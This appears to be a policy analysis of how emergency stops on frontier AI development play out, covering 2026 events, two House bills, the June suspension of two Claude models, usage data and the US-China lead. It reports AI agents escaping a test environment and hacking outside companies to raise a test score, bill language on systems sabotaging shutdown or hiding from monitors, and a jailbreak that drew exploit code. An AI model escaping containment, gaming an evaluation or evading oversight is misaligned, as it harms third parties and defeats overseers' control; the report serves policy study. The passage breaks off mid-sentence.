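# Forecasting the Second-Order Consequences of an Emergency Stop on AI Development

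## What an emergency stop is and who can order one

An emergency stop on AI is a sudden halt to the training, internal use or deployment of an AI model, or to all the work of a project or company that builds such models. A government can order one, and a company can impose one on itself. The direct effect is that the work stops. The second-order consequences follow from how other people respond to the halt. For example, rivals may catch up, engineers may resign, customers may move to another product, and regulators may no longer be able to see what the company is doing.

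Closing a bridge works the same way. Suppose a city shuts one overnight because an inspector has found a crack. The direct effect is that nobody drives across it. By the end of the week, drivers are cutting through a village with narrow streets and the ferry operator has raised fares. Some responses are welcome, though. Neighbouring towns inspect their own bridges, and the council funds repairs it had put off for years. Announcing the closure a few days ahead would probably have caused one of the worst responses, with lorry drivers hurrying across the cracked bridge before it shut.

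A halt in AI development can likewise have good or bad second-order effects. A less careful competitor might gain several months on the company that stopped. The halt might also prompt that competitor to check its own models for the fault that caused it, or give safety researchers time to study a system that the company would otherwise have replaced.

Each of these consequences is the difference between what happens after the stop and what would have happened without it, which is the baseline. Comparing the world after the stop with the world just before it is a mistake, because engineers leave AI companies every month and rivals gain ground even without a stop. Only the extra departures and extra ground count. Continuing development also has its own hazard, meaning the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A useful estimate therefore needs two conditional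 forecasts, which are probabilities of an event assuming that someone takes a stated action. One forecast assumes the stop goes ahead, and the other assumes it does not.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its main input is compute, the chips and machine time used to train and run models. In training, the developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Deployment means offering the model to outsiders, usually through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Internal use means use by the developer's own staff, who increasingly have the model write code and run experiments for the next one.

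One of these activities can stop while another continues. A company can withdraw a model from the public while its researchers keep using it at full speed.

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a developer with a four-month lead halts for three months while its follower keeps up the same pace, about one month of lead remains. That arithmetic is crude, partly because followers copy some of the leader's progress through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Halting the leader's deployment cuts off fresh outputs, so a stop can slow the follower as well.

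Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall such an open-weight model, so an order to stop deploying it comes too late for copies already downloaded. Open-weight models also matter when a stop applies to another company's product, because they are obvious candidates for substitution, meaning the replacement of a stopped model or developer with another that does the same work.

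### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, the sudden halt was mostly an idea on paper, and there was little occasion to try one. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the GPT-4 era, proposed that frontier developers voluntarily pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

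On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause was voluntary, but it was still an emergency stop in the full sense.

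A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 4 August the count had passed 1,300, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories worried that AI might soon do AI research itself and that capabilities would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", in a passage reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and asked the US to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers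 urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In September the heads of the companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing the rate at which AI models improve. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned them. The breach did minimal damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

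Amodei's pacing plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin attributed the preference for pacing over pausing to "a collective fatalism", the view that an indefinite pause is impractical if someone is bound to invent the technology eventually. AI stocks fell that week, so even talk of a slowdown had second-order consequences.

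Some were skeptical of the offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The skepticism has some merit because a limit that holds every developer in place favors whoever is ahead, and a forecaster should expect those behind to notice.

The case for pacing applies only partly to a sudden stop. Amodei dismissed the pause proposals of 2023, arguing that nobody could have said what to do with the extra time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. Current models are far more useful to study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. A halt of a few weeks would not provide that benefit, but it can contain a particular model while engineers find a fault, and the value of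 doing so needs a separate estimate. Amodei also distinguishes pacing from stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has its own set of four pacing options. Any pacing plan must still cover what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous this week.

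### The choices that define a stop

"Emergency stop" can mean anything from blocking one model for a few days to shutting down every large training run in a country. Six choices define a particular stop, and each most strongly affects a different response.

- The target can be a model, a project, a developer or the whole field. This mostly decides who gains, because customers of a stopped model may fall back on the same company's older one, while customers and staff of a stopped company have to look elsewhere.
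- The activity halted can be training, internal use, deployment or some mix of them. Halting deployment hits users first, whereas halting training or internal use eats into the developer's lead.
- The trigger can be an accident, a test result or an official's judgement that an accident is coming. It affects what developers are willing to disclose, since a stop that only a reported incident can set off gives them a reason to hide incidents.
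- Notice can run from none to months. The more of it there is, the more time a developer has to rush work through before the deadline, and the more time users have to prepare.
- Length affects whether staff wait or leave, and how much compute overhang builds up. That term means chips or methods that accumulate during a stop and allow unusually fast progress when it ends.
- The condition for lifting the stop affects how the developer spends the time. A specific repair gives its engineers something to do, and an undefined one gives its lobbyists something to do.

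The choices that define a stop, such as its scope and length, interact, so a forecast for stops in general is nearly useless. A ten-day block on one product and a six-month halt to a company's training will benefit different parties, lead to different resignations and get different press coverage.

### Two bills of 23 July 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each create a power to order a stop. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is a general framework for overseeing frontier developers, with the emergency power in Section 8. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with shutdown. Its draft is stamped 13 July, so the idea predates the disclosure.

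| | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Whom it can reach | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Companies that offer outsiders a system whose compute cost over $100 million and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
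| Activity | Development (including training), internal use or deployment, in whole or part | Running the system and access to it |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with or without an incident | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | None required |
| Length | Provisional order up to 45 days, then final orders of up to 90 days, renewable | No end date |
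| Condition for lifting | The order must state one, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets it | None |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, fines of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million a day for other breaches |
| Appeal | Hearing on request within 10 days; courts only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

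The triggers differ in how much harm they require and in whether an event must already have happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt. The Kill Switch Act applies only after an event has happened, but it has a lower threshold for harm, at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It requires no damage if a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal its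 developer never intended.

The government could have argued that either power covered the Hugging Face breach, but both arguments might have failed. The Kill Switch Act excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they reached the open internet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to rely on possible future harm, arguing that the agents had escaped control and that a stronger version might do a billion dollars' worth of damage.

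The two acts also differ on training. Every action on the Kill Switch Act's list concerns a running system: stopping it from answering, cutting off users, suspending accounts, shutting it down. The words "may include" introduce the list, which leaves a little room to argue that an order could go further. A developer under an order limited to these actions could keep training its next model, so it would lose customers and revenue but little of its technical lead. Under a FRONTIER Act order, it could lose that lead too. A FRONTIER Act order could also be much narrower, because the Secretary may limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or channels, or to the time that a specified safeguard is missing.

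Under the FRONTIER Act, if Commerce serves a provisional order on day 0, the developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision comes by day 40 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on day 45, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, which leaves five days in the slowest case. A final order made on day 45 runs to day 135. After that the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk each time. For up to six weeks, no court can lift the order unless the developer brings a constitutional claim, and staff, customers and investors would have to act on a guess about the outcome.

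Rivals might not all know about an emergency stop. The Secretary must send every order to congressional committees within three days and must publish final orders, but does not have to publish provisional ones. Customers would notice a halt to deployment within minutes. But only the company, the department and Congress might know about a provisional halt to training, in principle for weeks, and rivals could not respond until they learned of it.

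Under Section 8, an order also covers modified versions of the stopped model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. This prevents a developer from getting round the order by distilling its own system. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, but not an unconnected rival that has been training a model on the same outputs.

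The Kill Switch Act has stronger provisions for preparation than the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to build and maintain the ability to shut their systems down before any emergency, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. After a shutdown order, the company must preserve the model's weights, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which the department must then verify by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require that companies be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Those provisions directly affect how much harm users suffer. The FRONTIER Act provides early warning through the independent verifiers that the largest developers must hire, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according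 to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would let an outsider start the process without waiting for the company to report on itself.

### Who can order a stop today

Neither bill is law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add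 language on containing models. In mid-September, Congress still had no consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep their own stricter laws, which the July text would have restricted. No new bill text had followed by late November.

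For now, a stop in the United States comes either from a developer, as OpenAI's did in July, or from officials who stretch a power that Congress wrote for something else. The Commerce Department stretched its power in June 2026, when it issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only power that any federal official, including the President, could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to Section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown that rested on that ground. An export control that rested on another national-security ground might still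 be allowed.

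## Start from the closest precedent: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

A forecaster should start with the most similar stop that has already happened and adjust for the differences, much as an estate agent values a house from the sale price of the one next door. Reasoning from first principles is a worse starting point because it can produce equally plausible stories in which a stop hands the lead to China or hardly anybody notices. A past case provides evidence of how large the effects were, which these stories lack. But a single case can't show how often an effect occurs, and it is easy to blame a stop for everything that came after it.

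The closest case so far is the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for 19 days in June 2026. A US agency issued the order, which took effect immediately and applied to frontier models. OpenAI's voluntary pause a month later was more like a halt in development, but customers cannot see a pause in training, so it leaves little trace in usage data.

### Nineteen days in June

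On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Its other models stayed available.

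The order therefore reached much further in practice than its text did, and a forecaster should ask what a company can technically do on the same evening it receives any such order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. A developer with such checks could keep a model running for Americans, so a second order of this kind might be much less disruptive.

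Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific reason. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, relayed reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and that the White House then worried about China getting access to Mythos. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, describes a jailbreak of Fable. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts are compatible because Fable and Mythos run on the same model, so a bad enough jailbreak of Fable would give anybody the abilities of Mythos.

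Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was nowhere near that serious. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its follow-up tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified them, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that recalling a commercial model over one narrow jailbreak would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

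Anthropic had obvious reasons to play the finding down. It reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre came to regard its safeguards as extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of the centre's view. For forecasting, who was right about the evidence matters less than the disagreement itself, because the suspension lasted until the parties settled it.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter that let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms and soon after through the big cloud providers.

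Anthropic brought Fable back with a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks something, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. For the first week, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they were to pay for it with credits. Anthropic later extended subscribers' full access to 12 July. It did not present the cap as a government demand, so the cap may have been unrelated to the stop.

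The negotiation seems to have produced some benefits. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and compute for joint testing. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could prevent a future stop over a similar finding, or speed up a stop over a serious one.

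How much of this the suspension caused depends on what would have happened without it. The US government had set out its approach to frontier models in an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the directive, and Anthropic describes its promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government preview before their wider release in July, but some version of that preview would probably have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence of a second-order consequence.

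### Where the usage went

Most claims that the suspension helped China are based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use more than 400 AI models and switch freely between them. OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June, more than double the number at the end of May and 78% more than American models handled. Nikkei concluded that the risk of sudden government action had pushed companies towards Chinese models.

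The data support this only weakly. The headline is about US firms, but the token counts cover OpenRouter's customers everywhere. The counts also miss most of the places where people use AI. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) notes that they exclude traffic on developers' own services, and that tokens do not measure users or spending. A subscriber who lost Fable in Anthropic's app and opened ChatGPT instead would not appear in them. Nikkei's most prominent example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, switched to save money. Its chief executive wrote that Chinese models and other steps had "cut our AI spend nearly in half".

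The shift towards Chinese models also began before the suspension. By mid-September they had led American models in call volume on OpenRouter for 20 consecutive weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The streak therefore began at the end of April, more than six weeks before the directive and just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), it had reached 30 weeks by late November. Fable had come back long before then. Price explains a lot of the shift. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's real impact happening now* quotes an OpenRouter comparison in which a million output tokens cost $0.18 from the cheapest supplier of DeepSeek V4 Flash and $30 from GPT-5.5. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* attributes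 most of DeepSeek's gain to work by AI agents, which use tokens very quickly.

Growth in June could still have been faster than the trend. Chinese models' tokens doubled in about a month, then grew at roughly half that pace over the next eleven weeks, reaching 61.2 trillion. But the tallies by country probably cover only the most-used models. Chinese and American models together account for 83 of the 127 trillion tokens in the September week, and other countries' models are unlikely to have handled the remaining third. OpenRouter's chart also groups all models outside the top ten into "Others". If the tallies do leave out less-used models, a new model that climbs into the chart adds its whole volume to its country's total at once, and part of June's jump is an artefact.

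A breakdown by company would be more useful. *Quantitative Analysis*, an unsigned post on yage.ai, gives one based on OpenRouter's daily data on prompt tokens (the text that users send in). The last column below shows the post's totals multiplied by Anthropic's share.

| Week in June 2026 | Total prompt tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | Anthropic's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 4.6 trillion |
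| 9–15 (release, then suspension) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22 (suspension) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 (suspension) | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 5.6 trillion |

GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share, but its numbers are only reliable enough to make this a lead to check. The zeros for GLM are wrong, because the post's own daily figures show about 63 billion GLM tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total. In the first two weeks, the shares of the eight companies it lists add up to almost exactly 100%, which leaves nothing for other companies on a marketplace with hundreds of models. Its total for the release week is also far below the 47.1 trillion tokens that Digital Today reported from OpenRouter for the week ending 15 June. Counting only prompts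 may explain part of that gap.

Taken at face value, the table still suggests a smaller loss than the post does. The post measures Anthropic's loss from the week of Fable's release, when curious programmers were trying it, and gets 3.1 percentage points. Measured from the week before, the loss is 1.5 points, even though Anthropic's tokens rose by about a fifth. The right baseline is the share Anthropic would have had in late June with Fable still on sale, which neither week provides. That share might have been above 20.7% if the enthusiasm had lasted, or back near 19% if it had not. A fair guess is a loss of one to four points on this one marketplace.

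The daily figures help more with GLM, because the suspension and the release of a strong new model, GLM-5.2, came a few days apart. Programmers who had lost Fable did not turn to GLM until the new model arrived. Fable was suspended on the evening of 12 June, and over the next three days GLM handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, which is less than usual, even on the Monday. On 16 June Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and GLM's traffic rose to 262 billion. The next day, when the weights came out, it reached 600 billion.

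The suspension may have made users more willing to try GLM-5.2. Clark (2026), in *The Open Weight Models that Matter*, written for OpenRouter, called the directive a "geopolitical tailwind" for the model, since nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a company runs itself. Clark also reported that GLM-5.2 scored only about 5 points below Fable on a broad index of model ability and cost much less than closed frontier models. A model like that would have found users even without the suspension. A customer who stayed with GLM after 1 July for the sake of continuity would be better evidence that the suspension helped it, but market shares don't show why customers stayed.

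By 27 June, rivals Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had also launched models and marketed them as alternatives to the suspended ones, according to Constantin (2026), *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Two weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch, so the suspension probably affected the timing and marketing more than the technology.

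### A natural experiment on GitHub

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how losing Fable affected people's work. The data come from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the project. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could see who had used Fable and when.

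The study followed 297 developers who submitted at least one pull request naming Fable during its first three days on sale. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable. Hua compared the two groups with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group. If Fable users' merge rate fell by three points when the model vanished and everybody else's fell by two, the suspension gets the blame for one. The model is:

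$$M_{it} = d_i + c_t + b_1 B_{it} + b_2 S_{it} + b_3 R_{it} + e_{it}$$

The outcome $M_{it}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The term $d_i$ accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, $c_t$ accounts for anything that affected everyone on that day, and $e_{it}$ is noise. The terms $B$, $S$ and $R$ mark the Fable users' pull requests before the release, during the three days on sale and after the return. Each $b$ compares its period with the suspension. The main estimate, $(b_2 + b_3)/2$, is the average advantage of the two periods with Fable over the suspension.

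That advantage was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a modest gain. The developers also did not slow down during the suspension, when they opened 5.0 pull requests a day each, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards. Yet Fable had scored almost 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tools work that the older model could already do.

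The merge rate is an insensitive measure, however. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged whichever model they had, which leaves little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly means that the developer was satisfied. Neither the merge rate nor the number of pull requests would show that a task took an extra hour or that someone put off a hard project until July. Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades and found no rise in the merge rate. This makes the small effect more credible, but it relies on the same insensitive measure.

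Fable's share of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests fell from 82.3% while it was on sale to 0.9% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%. Most of the visible substitution was therefore to other Anthropic models. These shares don't capture moves to rivals, because a pull request written with GLM or GPT-5.5 carries no Claude line. An indirect check is how much of everything the developers submitted was Claude-labelled. This was 16.5% in the three release days and 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before Fable existed. A mass move to rivals should have pushed it below that.

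After Fable returned, its share recovered only to 26.9%. This looks like lasting damage from a short stop, but there are other explanations:

- The first three days were a honeymoon. Hua selected people who tried Fable at once, and some of them would have drifted back to cheaper or faster models by July without any suspension.
- The return coincided with the usage cap, the 4 July holiday and the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.
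- A third of the group's labelled pull requests after the return named no model, and most of those came from one developer with a custom footer. Without the unnamed ones, Fable's share is about 41%.

The fall is still large enough that a forecaster should not assume users come straight back. The stop itself may have caused anywhere from almost none of the fall to most of it.

### How users and commentators reacted

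*Quantitative Analysis* also followed discussions on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News. It reports that anger at the government peaked on the day of the directive and faded over the following two weeks, while distrust of Anthropic grew. Some users argued that a company that advertises how dangerous its products are should not be surprised when a government believes it. By 2 July, after the terms of return came out, complaints about Anthropic's business practices had overtaken complaints about the government. The post does not explain how it scored these moods, so the order of the shifts is more reliable than their size.

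Some of the resentment predated the stop. Hours before the directive arrived, *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported a backlash among Western researchers over limits that Anthropic had put on Fable to keep Chinese AI labs out. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that users complained about refused biology questions and restricted coding after the model came back. A planner can expect users to judge a stop partly by what they get back. If the repaired model refuses more requests, the resentment lasts longer and users blame the company.

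*Fable's Return and Fallout* also objected to the process. It argued that companies need to know in advance which standards they must meet, and that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive suppliers. The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board. The incentive for other countries is plausible, but they would take years to act on it, and 19 days of usage data could not confirm it. Other developers may have read the order as a quarrel with one company, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. An order against a company on better terms with the administration might alarm them more.

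### The employees who lost access

The ban on foreign employees using the models was the only part of the order that applied to Anthropic's own staff. It could have mattered a lot, because developers rely heavily on their best models to build the next ones. Neither of Anthropic's two statements describes how the lockout affected its work, how many people it affected or whether American staff kept using the models. The lockout did not stop Anthropic from releasing Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but both models were presumably well advanced by 12 June, and foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8. Outsiders would not be able to see a delay of a week or two in later research. Forecasters have no measured effect to start from, so estimates for a longer lockout need a wide range.

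### Which forecasts the case can support

The June suspension is a good starting point for forecasting the effects of a block of a few weeks on a new product whose maker still sells something nearly as good. The forecast for such a block should be little measurable loss of output among programmers, a heavy shift to the same company's older model, a small loss of market share and an incomplete return of users once the block ends. Forecasts for other stops should adjust for each difference from June. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had built anything around it. *Quantitative Analysis* noted that the research firm Forrester judged Anthropic's direct losses limited for that reason. Blocking a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would do more harm. So would an order against all of a developer's models, because users could not switch to another of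 its models, as Fable's users could with Opus 4.8.

The case provides almost no evidence about how much rivals catch up technically when a developer stops training, because the directive halted access but left Anthropic free to develop new models. Z.ai gained users in June, but the suspension did not bring it weeks closer to Anthropic in technical progress.

The June suspension also doesn't help estimate resignations. Engineers leave when they expect their work to stay frozen, and most of Anthropic's work continued. The suspension doesn't help estimate compute overhang either, because the order did not halt training. The directive took effect immediately, which left no time for a rush before the deadline, but an order with 30 days' notice could produce one.

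Oversight is a partial exception. In the negotiation, the government secured promises of more access to Anthropic's models, which would let overseers see more of the work rather than less. But Anthropic had a reason to cooperate because it wanted its product back on sale. A developer that faced an indefinite halt or could move its work abroad would have less reason to grant access.

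## Estimate how much rivals gain

The June suspension gives no figure for the ground rivals make up while a developer stands still, so a forecaster has to build one from parts:

1. Name the rivals and what each could gain, which might be technical ground, customers or a contract.
2. Estimate the lead over each of them, preferably in the ability that prompted the stop.
3. Subtract the progress each rival draws from the leader through distillation, published methods and theft, because that supply dwindles once the leader stops.
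4. Check that the rival has the compute to use the opening.
5. Ask whether the rival would speed up because of the stop or merely keep going.

A rival that keeps its usual pace still gains ground during a stop, because the leader would otherwise have advanced too. Simple arithmetic can estimate most of that gain. A rival may also speed up, for example by hiring engineers left idle by the stop or persuading its government to provide more chips. Estimating the additional gain requires evidence about the rival's motives and spare capacity, which is much harder to find.

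### How far ahead the United States is

If an order halts one American company, its nearest rivals, which are also American, can keep working. The US lead over China then shrinks by no more than the gap between the stopped company and the next American one. The US could lose its whole lead only if every American frontier developer stopped, and most warnings about losing to China assume that case.

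In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, the writer Dan Wang put it at 6 to 9 months. Test scores can make the gap look much smaller, because a few points can take months to gain. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford report in which the two countries' top models are 2.7% apart.

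The US lead over China has also both shrunk and grown. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, tracks the lead on an index that combines more than 50 tests. It fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 158.

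An overall index can hide the ability that matters. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 32.2% for hacking in July 2026, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on a hacking test where Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* in The Next Web. Anyone who had used the July figure to plan a stop prompted by hacking agents would have badly overestimated the time available.

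### Subtract what rivals borrow

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that planning should be based on what the gap would be if the US slowed down, rather than on the present gap. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US. The derived part includes distillation, which they think deserves the most attention, along with smuggled chips, espionage and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

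Distillation may be happening on a very large scale. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies and says they used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's allegations against its competitors. SCSP also warns that test scores cannot show how much Chinese progress comes from engineering and how much from copying. Prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

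How long rivals can keep copying the leader depends on whether training or deployment stops. If only training stops, the leader's current models stay on sale, and rivals can distill them until their own models are nearly as good. After that, rivals have nothing newer to copy. If deployment stops, rivals immediately lose access to new outputs but keep those they have already collected. In both cases, they can still use published methods and stolen files.

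Accounting for all this, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, which is longer than the raw lead of 4 to 8 months. It does not show how it reached this estimate, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

### What a 3-month and an 18-month stop would do

Call the raw lead $L$, the catch-up time $T$ and the length of the stop $s$, all in months. If the follower advances steadily during the stop, the remaining lead is

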